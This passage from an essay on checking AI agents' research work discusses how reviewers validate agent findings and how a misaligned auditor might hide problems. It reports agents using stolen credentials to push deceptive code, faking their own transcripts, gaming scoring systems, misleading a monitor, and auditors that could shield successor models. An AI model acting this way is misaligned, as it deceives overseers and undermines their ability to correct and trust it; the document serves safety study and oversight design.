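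Spot checks were of limited use because the investigators often couldn't interpret a quoted message or piece of reasoning without reading a lot of the surrounding text. The agents' reports were also hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators therefore had to accept much of what the agents told them.

The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to another company's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the culprit had approval from "the board". This was a message board used by the agents taking part in the scheme, and Albergotti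 compares the reasoning to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

This bias is difficult to correct because the analysis agents also chose most of the examples that people read. A person can disagree with how an agent describes an example, but can't easily notice that the agent passed over a worse one. Asking a second agent didn't help here, which is unsurprising if the two shared the bias.

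Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, the main transcript analyst, writes that the team learned of several key events only on its third visit, and properly understood many of them only on the last day. In one of these events, some agents faked parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this. A new search aimed at tampering led to at least 96 cases, but it still missed some examples that the investigators already knew about.

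Other parts of the agents' work were easy to check. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action, so the agents wrote software to estimate it from the few times that were known. The investigators tested the software by hiding known times one by one and comparing them with the estimates. In about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. OpenAI also supplied the exact times of 20 actions. The tests had a weakness, since most covered periods with many known times nearby, and the worst estimate was off by about nine hours. But they allowed three people to check a large piece of work without reading it all. There was no similar test for a summary of an agent's motives. Similarly, in interpretability research, a person can rerun an ablation but has no such simple test for a claim about what an attention head is for.

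METR concludes that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the time available without AI. That seems right given the amount of text, but it doesn't mean the AI analysis was good enough. With more time or narrower questions, the investigators could have checked more of it themselves. Greenblatt thinks the difficulty of overseeing agents is growing faster than the help that better models provide. One incident can't establish that trend, but Greenblatt gives a reason to expect worse problems. These agents reasoned in ordinary language, whereas future agents may reason mostly in their activations. Investigators would then need interpretability tools to find out what the agents had been thinking.

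### Validation debt

Most laboratories don't have a deadline like this, so they can put off reading agents' results, which is how validation debt builds up. Goodfire distinguishes between debt from code and debt from experiments.

Unreviewed code creates "deep" debt. An agent can quickly write an application that nobody on the team understands. The team then has to use agents to fix or extend it, which makes the code even harder for people to follow. Unreviewed experiments create only "shallow" debt, since a mistake in a study of one attention head needn't affect a separate study of another.

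The distinction is useful, but how useful depends on what people do with the results. Goodfire also reports that its researchers often start several follow-up experiments immediately after one succeeds. If the success came from a bug, all the follow-ups may start from a false assumption.

The more unreviewed findings a conclusion depends on, the more likely it is that at least one of them is wrong. Suppose each finding has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. If a conclusion depends on five findings, the chance that all five are correct is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If each finding has a 1% chance of being wrong, that rises to about 95%.

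Some interpretability results are also more like code than experiments, because other work relies on them. Any auditing agent or software that uses a feature's label will probably treat the label as a fact about the model. Thousands of unreviewed labels in a shared database could therefore create deep debt, even though each came from a small experiment.

Researchers can at least disclose when they haven't fully checked their agents' work. Agents collected and analysed all the data in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), which covers the pace of discoveries in many fields. METR did its best to audit the results and warns that "mistakes likely remain". Readers can then treat the findings more cautiously, but they can't tell from the warning which numbers to doubt.

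Checking results later also requires good records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research. Code was released for 83% of them, but the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) or execution records needed to reproduce a run were released for only 38%. A reviewer who reruns the code without the seed and gets a different result may find it hard to tell whether the original was wrong or the difference is due to chance.

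Goodfire tries to keep its records usable by having agents work in notebooks, which store code, results and notes in one file. Each notebook gets a date and a descriptive name. When agents wrote ordinary scripts, they left many near-copies with names such as "run_analysis_fixed_parallel.py", and a reviewer would have had to work out which one produced the result.

*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using agents in mathematics and machine learning, warns that agents' output may be even harder to assess for outsiders than for the researchers who used the agents. This is another reason not to put off reviewing the output for too long. The researcher who gave the agent its task may remember why a strange choice made sense, but may later forget or leave.

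### How many reviewers a laboratory would need

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 agents, and each produces one finding per working day. That makes 500 findings a week. If a person needs two hours to check each one, the laboratory needs

500 × 2 / 40 = 25 full-time reviewers,

assuming that they do nothing else for 40 hours a week. With only five reviewers, it can check 100 findings a week, so its validation debt grows by 400 a week, or 20,800 a year.

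The answer is very sensitive to the time each review takes.

| Time per finding | Reviewers needed for 500 findings a week |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6.25 |
| 2 hours | 25 |
| 2.3 hours (the average for open questions in the study by Bai and colleagues) | 29 |
| 3 days of 8 hours | 300 |

Some reviews do take as long as three days. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, experts graded agents' papers on questions they had already studied for months. They spent "days on the review" of each paper, so the study covered only two. A full paper contains more than one finding, but the example still shows that two hours may not be enough to judge whether a study answered its question.

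A single review may also be unreliable. The same paper describes two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same submissions and disagreed on whether to accept about a quarter of them. Those reviewers judged quality and importance as well as correctness, so people checking specific findings should agree more often. But a laboratory that wants two people to check each finding needs 50 reviewers instead of 25.

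Leading AI companies already use enough agents to make reviewing their work a practical problem. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Experiments per researcher were also at their highest since tracking began in January 2025. If checking an agent's work took a third as long as the agent had spent on it, checking everything would take a person's entire day. However, OpenAI counts the time agents spend running, which includes tasks such as monitoring training runs that don't always produce a finding to review.

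In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as quickly as Claude writes it. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledges that this figure overstates the gain in productivity, but the amount of code still matters to reviewers, even if some of it isn't very useful.

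Anthropic has responded by having an automated reviewer read every proposed change. The company tested the reviewer on old code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. People had missed these bugs, so catching a third of them is an improvement. But two-thirds would still have got through, and Anthropic doesn't say how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised.

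The company also reports that its staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than a year ago. It sees this as evidence that Claude's work has improved, which is probably true. But people who read less of an agent's work will also correct it less, so a laboratory with a growing backlog shouldn't use the number of corrections as its only measure of quality.

### What a random sample can show

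A laboratory that can't check everything can check a random sample. Suppose it has 10,000 findings, and reviewers check 300 of them and find no errors. If a share p of all findings is wrong, the chance of a clean sample is approximately

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

The chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 300 findings falls to 5% when the share of wrong findings, p, is 0.99%. If the sample contains no errors, the laboratory can therefore say with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of its findings are wrong. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives approximately the same limit (3/300 = 1%). Reviewing the sample takes 600 hours, compared with 20,000 to check everything.

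The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every error in the sample. If they notice only 80%, the limit rises to about 1.2%. If they notice every error and find one among the 300, it rises to about 1.6%. The result also applies only to the kind of work in the sample, so a laboratory that switches its agents to a new model or a different kind of experiment needs a new sample.

A clean sample gives much less protection against a rare but serious error. An error rate of 1% would still mean 100 wrong findings among the 10,000. If only one finding has a serious flaw, perhaps in an experiment that a safety decision depends on, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Reviewers would have to check 9,500 findings to have a 95% chance of including it.

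Random samples are much better at revealing common problems. If 10% of findings are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of containing at least one error and takes only 60 hours to check. Unsupported claims are currently so common in agents' reports that many laboratories would probably learn a lot from a smaller sample.

The investigation at OpenAI shows how useful a small sample can be. On their second visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. To estimate how much was missing, they took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript, so they concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing.

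OpenAI then searched more carefully and traced six of the 15. The reviewer's errors matter here because six out of 15 is much weaker evidence that most of the activity was missing. OpenAI resolved the doubt with a larger sample of about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, of which it could trace only 25%. It invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. These contained most of what Greenblatt now considers the key parts of the story, so a check of 100 messages had a large effect on the final report.

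### Choosing what to review

Reviewers can start with the findings that look most likely to be wrong, or that would do the most harm if they were, instead of choosing at random. Bowman did something similar by starting with the transcripts that Petri had scored highest. The table compares the options for 10,000 findings that take two hours each to check, assuming reviewers recognise every error they see.

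| Method | Time | Chance of finding one particular flaw | What it shows about the error rate | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 20,000 hours | 100% | The exact rate | A small number of findings that support an important decision |
| Check 300 at random | 600 hours | 3% | A reliable estimate, or a limit of about 1% if there are no errors | Measuring how far to trust an agent |
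| Check the 300 ranked as most risky | 600 hours | Depends on the ranking | Very little | Looking for rare, serious problems |

Ranking can be far more efficient than random sampling. If an AI reviewer puts the flawed finding among its top 300 half of the time, people have a 50% chance of catching it, compared with 3% for a random sample. A ranking can be useful even if most of the top findings are false alarms, as long as people have time to dismiss them.

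But a ranking helps people find only the kinds of problem it measures. In the OpenAI investigation, the search for deception didn't reveal the faked transcripts, and spending more time on its top-rated examples might never have revealed them. If people find no errors in the top 300 findings, they can't assume that the other 9,700 are sound, because the agent may have ranked them badly.

A laboratory can reduce this risk by combining the two methods. For example, it could check the 200 findings with the highest risk scores and 100 chosen at random from the rest. If the random sample contains no errors, the laboratory can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 3% of the rest are wrong. If the sample contains errors, reviewers can find out why the ranking missed them and improve the ranking.

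A good ranking should also account for how much harm a finding would do if it were wrong. Suppose a feature label has a 30% chance of being wrong, while a claim that a model has no hidden goal has a 2% chance. If an error in the safety claim would do 100 times as much harm, the safety claim's expected harm is 0.02 × 100 = 2, compared with 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the label. Reviewers should check the safety claim first, even though it is more likely to be correct. Harm is hard to estimate precisely, but a rough estimate is often enough to rank a claim that affects a model's release above a label that nobody uses.

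The harm from a wrong finding can also change after the agent has finished, because a label that nobody uses today may become part of a safety audit next month. One solution is to leave most findings unchecked until someone wants to rely on them. If people build on only 25 of the 500 findings produced each week, checking those takes 50 hours, slightly more than one full-time job. Goodfire's shallow debt would then stay shallow, because unread results would serve only as ideas for further work. The laboratory would need to record which findings each new experiment depends on, and its agents would have to wait for a person to check a finding before building on it.

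## When the investigating agent may itself be misaligned

The checks described so far assume that agents' mistakes are accidental. A misaligned agent, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, might also hide what it finds. This risk matters most when a developer uses one model to judge whether another is safe.

Developers already do some of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned Claude models. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes having Claude review 9.2 million transcripts for cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems. Anthropic has also written that it might one day want Claude to "directly align its stronger successors". If the older model is flawed or hostile, it could approve a newer one with the same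 fault.

### Blind spots and deception

An auditing agent may pass a dangerous model because it misses the problem, perhaps because both models learned from similar data. It may also notice the problem and leave it out of its report. These failures need different remedies, even though they could produce identical reports.

An honest auditor that overlooks a certain kind of problem will usually overlook it in tests too, so a laboratory can measure the weakness with planted behaviours and then work on it. These tests don't rule out deception, because a deceptive auditor can find every planted behaviour and still approve the one model it wants to protect. Better tools won't help, because the auditor already knows about the problem it is hiding.

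Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden goal. If an honest auditor would find the goal 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean audit reduces that chance to 2.2%. Now suppose that if the model has a hidden goal, there is a 50% chance that the auditor shares it and keeps quiet. The detection rate falls to 0.5 × 80% = 40%, and a clean audit reduces the chance of a hidden goal only to 6.3%.

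The 50% in this example is the share of auditors that are deceptive when the new model has something to hide. That share could be much higher than the share among all auditors if goals pass from one generation to the next. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes one way this could happen, in which a misaligned model working inside an AI company tries to "poison its successor".

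It is unclear how likely this is with current models. The agents that faked parts of their transcripts in the OpenAI incident were covering up their own scheme, which is different from protecting a future model. But they showed that agents will tamper with the records investigators rely on.

### Errors that reviewers are least likely to notice

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that honest agents could also lead a developer to release a misaligned model. They set sabotage aside and consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to show that the next one is safe. The plan produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

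The danger lies in the work that Bowkis and colleagues call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". Unlike proving a theorem, these tasks have no clear criteria for success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. One example is deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour after release. Researchers can't safely check this directly, because they would have to give a possibly dangerous model the chance to do serious harm.

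Training on human approval makes the remaining errors harder to find. Suppose an agent's reports contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would notice 50. Training removes 45 of the noticeable errors and none of the others. The agent now makes 55 errors, so its work has improved, but reviewers notice only 5 of them. A laboratory that still believes its reviewers catch half of all errors will estimate that the reports contain 10 errors instead of 55.

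Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the test file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model.

Studies that are each correct can still support a wrong conclusion if they share an assumption. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of scheming and ten studies look for signs of it. Each study always comes out clean if the model isn't scheming, and half the time if it is. If the studies are independent, ten clean results reduce the chance of scheming to about 1 in 9,000.

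But suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten studies rest on a false assumption and would come out clean whatever the model was like. A scheming model then passes all of them with probability

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.10,

and ten clean results reduce the chance of scheming only to about 1 in 90. Another 90 studies based on the same assumption would hardly change this, so the volume of research that agents can produce is little help here.

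Anthropic's August report combines evidence in this way to conclude that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in its models. Its four arguments are based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and the current alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports a conclusion no stronger than "unlikely". The stronger conclusion is reasonable if the arguments could fail independently, but experience with earlier models is reassuring only if the assessments of those models were right, and those assessments probably used some of the same methods as the current one.

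Bowkis and colleagues offer an argument and a few examples, so they can't say how common such errors will be. They accept that human research has the same problems and that many of today's agent errors are fairly easy to catch. Their strongest point is that the first clear sign of a remaining error in alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, could be a misaligned model already in use. In most other sciences, later work eventually exposes mistakes.

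### Automated researchers with a score to improve

The argument implies that automated research is safer when something other than human opinion decides whether it worked. Two Anthropic projects tried this.

In the earlier one, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. This resembles the problem people will face if they have to supervise models more capable than themselves. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered,

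PGR = (result − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score).

For example, if the weak model scores 60% and training on correct labels would give 80%, a result of 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, and scored 0.23. The agents scored 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents because they could invent new methods and submit answers for scoring as often as they liked.

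The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. On maths questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On programming questions, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they didn't need the weak model's labels. They also extracted correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and seeing whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and after they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

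Testing on different data didn't always expose the shortcuts, because some of the patterns held there too. The best legitimate method carried over from chat to maths and programming. But when the researchers tried another of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was 0.5 points, which could have been noise. They suspect they hadn't drawn out the model's knowledge well enough, so this one trial doesn't show whether the methods work at scale.

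Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) made cheating harder for the agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving out private information. For each problem, they trained a small model to do better on three to five public benchmarks. The agents submitted the trained model and never saw the test questions. The researchers also held back another benchmark that the agents didn't know about.

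Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results and couldn't change the description afterwards. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the code matched the description. The same checks would also suit interpretability agents, which often describe experiments that aren't in their code.

The agents' best method improved the score on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The researchers also asked 28 people with AI safety experience to propose methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people had up to eight hours each and couldn't test and revise their ideas.

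The agents' measured advantage also depends heavily on the human baseline. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while six human researchers closed an average of 20%. But the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it made training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer (some attempts involved more than one of these). One agent planned to use a forbidden kind of training example and wrote that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. This is deliberate deception, but its purpose was to raise a score, apparently with no longer-term aim, much like the behaviour of the auditors that learned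 to game their training rewards.

The true rate of cheating could be higher, because the monitor was also Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that it caught most cases, since the model still tends to reveal its misbehaviour in its reasoning. An agent that stopped revealing it would be much harder to catch. Having another developer's model review the same 1,601 records would be a fairly inexpensive way to look for cases that Claude missed.

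The experiment most like a real handover used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet's training closed 65% of the gap to a perfect alignment score, compared with 72% for the released model. However, the score came from Petri, an AI auditor, and Sonnet was optimising for that score. In the main experiments, Petri was a separate test that played no part in choosing the methods.

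Both projects fit what Bowkis and colleagues would expect, but neither tests the most important part of their argument. A measurable goal let the agents make rapid progress, and the researchers could recognise cheating because they had defined success in advance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise. Wen and colleagues found the agents' methods easier to check than to invent, but they expect that agents rewarded only for results will produce ideas that people struggle to verify.

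### Which interpretability claims have an objective check

Some interpretability claims are about as easy to score as a benchmark, and others aren't close.

| Claim | Objective check | What still depends on judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling this head lowers the model's accuracy | Rerun the experiment | Very little |
| This label describes what activates the feature | Predict the feature's activity on new texts | Whether the model uses the feature that way |
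| This head avoids repeated names | Try sentences on which rival explanations disagree | Whether anyone has thought of the right rival |
| The model refused because it suspected a test | Change the suspicion and measure refusals | Whether the intervention changed only the suspicion |
| The model has no hidden goal | None | Whether the auditor looked in the right places |

A tool's high score also doesn't show that the explanation behind it is correct. One of Wen and colleagues' agents reached a PGR of 0.93 partly by searching the strong model's activations for a direction that separates true from false. The score is good evidence that the whole method works, but it doesn't establish that the direction represents truth, which an interpretability researcher would want to know.

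Safety decisions often depend on the last row of the table, where a deceptive auditor has the most freedom because it can pass a model by not mentioning a problem. If an auditor instead reports that a model sabotages code whenever a certain company's name appears, anyone with access can try the same prompt. A developer can therefore use an agent it doesn't trust to look for problems, as long as the developer doesn't treat a report of no problems from that agent as evidence of safety. The agent might waste reviewers' time with false alarms, but reviewers can test and dismiss those.

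### Choosing a more trustworthy auditor

An older model could do the auditing instead of the newest one. People have had longer to study it, and it has a record of use outside the laboratory, but it is probably worse at auditing. In the earlier example, the newest auditor found 80% of hidden goals when honest but was honest in only half of the cases that mattered, so it detected 40% overall. An older auditor that found 50% when honest, and was honest 95% of the time, would detect 47.5% and be the better choice. If it found only 40% when honest, it would detect 38%, and the newest model would be better.

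Nobody knows the chance that either model is honest, so we can't use the calculation to pick an auditor. But it shows why the model that scores best on a test of auditing skill isn't automatically the right one. The older model must also differ enough from the newer one to be worth using. If both come from the same developer, they may have learned from much of the same data, and the newer one may have trained on text the older one wrote.

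An investigating agent built on another developer's model is less likely to share a hidden goal that the audited model acquired in training. This offers less protection against ordinary blind spots, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Auditing a model's internals could also mean giving a competitor's system access to unreleased weights and training data. The developer could avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own computers, but it would be somewhat less capable.

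A developer could use several auditors and investigate every objection any of them raises, so that a deceptive auditor can't block another's objection. This fails if the developer lets one agent dismiss another's objections, as a second analysis agent tried to do in METR's investigation of the OpenAI incident.

### Planted cases and independent methods

Planted cases can test an auditor's honesty as well as its skill, provided the auditor can't tell them from real work. Suppose a laboratory mixes 100 planted problems into an auditor's real tasks. If the auditor suppresses one finding in ten, it will almost certainly suppress at least one of the planted ones. If it suppresses one in 1,000, the chance that it suppresses a planted one is only 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. An auditor that acts only to protect its successor might suppress a single finding in all its work.

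Models may also recognise a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a safety test in which the model pressured a real developer to approve harmful code. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic agreed that newer models behaved better in such tests, but disagreed about whether training had improved them or they had realised they were being tested. Similarly, an auditor might have a perfect record on planted cases because training improved it or because it realised it was being tested.

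Bowkis and colleagues at the institute suggest two tests that would suit interpretability. One is to tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, then see whether a team with AI help can find them. The other is to use research finished after a model's training data ends, so that the graders know the answer but the model doesn't. Interpretability has plenty of such results, and they are more realistic than deliberately inserted errors.

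Agreement between methods is more convincing when the methods could fail for different reasons. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which an auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour. If the same model grades the tests, monitors the transcripts and conducts the audits, a single flaw in that model could affect all three. Natural language autoencoders have a related weakness, because the model that writes the descriptions starts as a copy of the target model.

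At least one method should therefore not depend on a suspect model's judgement. Ordinary software can rerun an ablation or search the training data for a phrase. Anthropic's search for break-ins used both software and a model's judgement. An initial search by AI agents, covering about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set with internet access, which included a fourth break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged.

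The wider scan found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is reassuring, but finding all four is consistent with a detection rate as low as about 47%, and the researchers already knew what these incidents looked like. To better test Claude as a reviewer of its own model family, people or another developer's model could review a random sample of the transcripts Claude cleared.

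### Outside evaluators

Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts while assembling material for METR. Outside scrutiny can therefore help even before the reviewers read anything, because someone has to check that the records are complete. METR's staff have also spent three weeks testing defences at each of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, both exercises found new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the companies' AI agents.

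In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. They thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

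This should worry anyone who hopes to reuse the same argument for the next model, because an argument that depends on models' limited capabilities gets weaker as each generation improves. Auditing methods would have to compensate. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples, withheld from the public version of the report, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so the reviewers couldn't look for evidence that the company had missed or left out. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

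METR wants outsiders to have more to work with. In July 2026, it published a proposal for investigating AI systems after an incident, which sets out the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need and how they should share their findings. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, has explained why access to the finished model isn't enough. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make:

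- Training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never tried to do so while the company was using it internally.
- Someone would detect reasoning about subversion if it occurred.

An evaluator needs training records to check the first claim, which is especially relevant when an older model has helped train a newer one. The evaluator can test the second claim on the finished model, but needs internal logs to check the third and access to the monitoring system to check the fourth.

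In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that this lets outsiders examine information the company can't publish and then report their conclusions. The main drawback is that readers have to take the outsiders' interpretation largely on trust when evidence is withheld, which has already happened. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because that evidence might help competitors. METR could still disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

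Some critics don't think METR has earned that trust. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and says on its website that it receives model access and computing credits from those companies.

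METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the company's February report, found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. That is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't answer the criticism about authority, since Anthropic can publish the review and carry on. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that outside evaluation may achieve little if the findings carry no weight in a company's decisions.

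Outside evaluators also need AI agents to get through the material. METR's investigators used an OpenAI model to analyse what OpenAI's agents had done, and they came to doubt much of its analysis. Outside evaluators are more independent, but if they depend on the developer's own model, they may still see only what it reports. Access terms could therefore include the right to run a different auditor on the same records, and to read a random sample of them without any agent's help.
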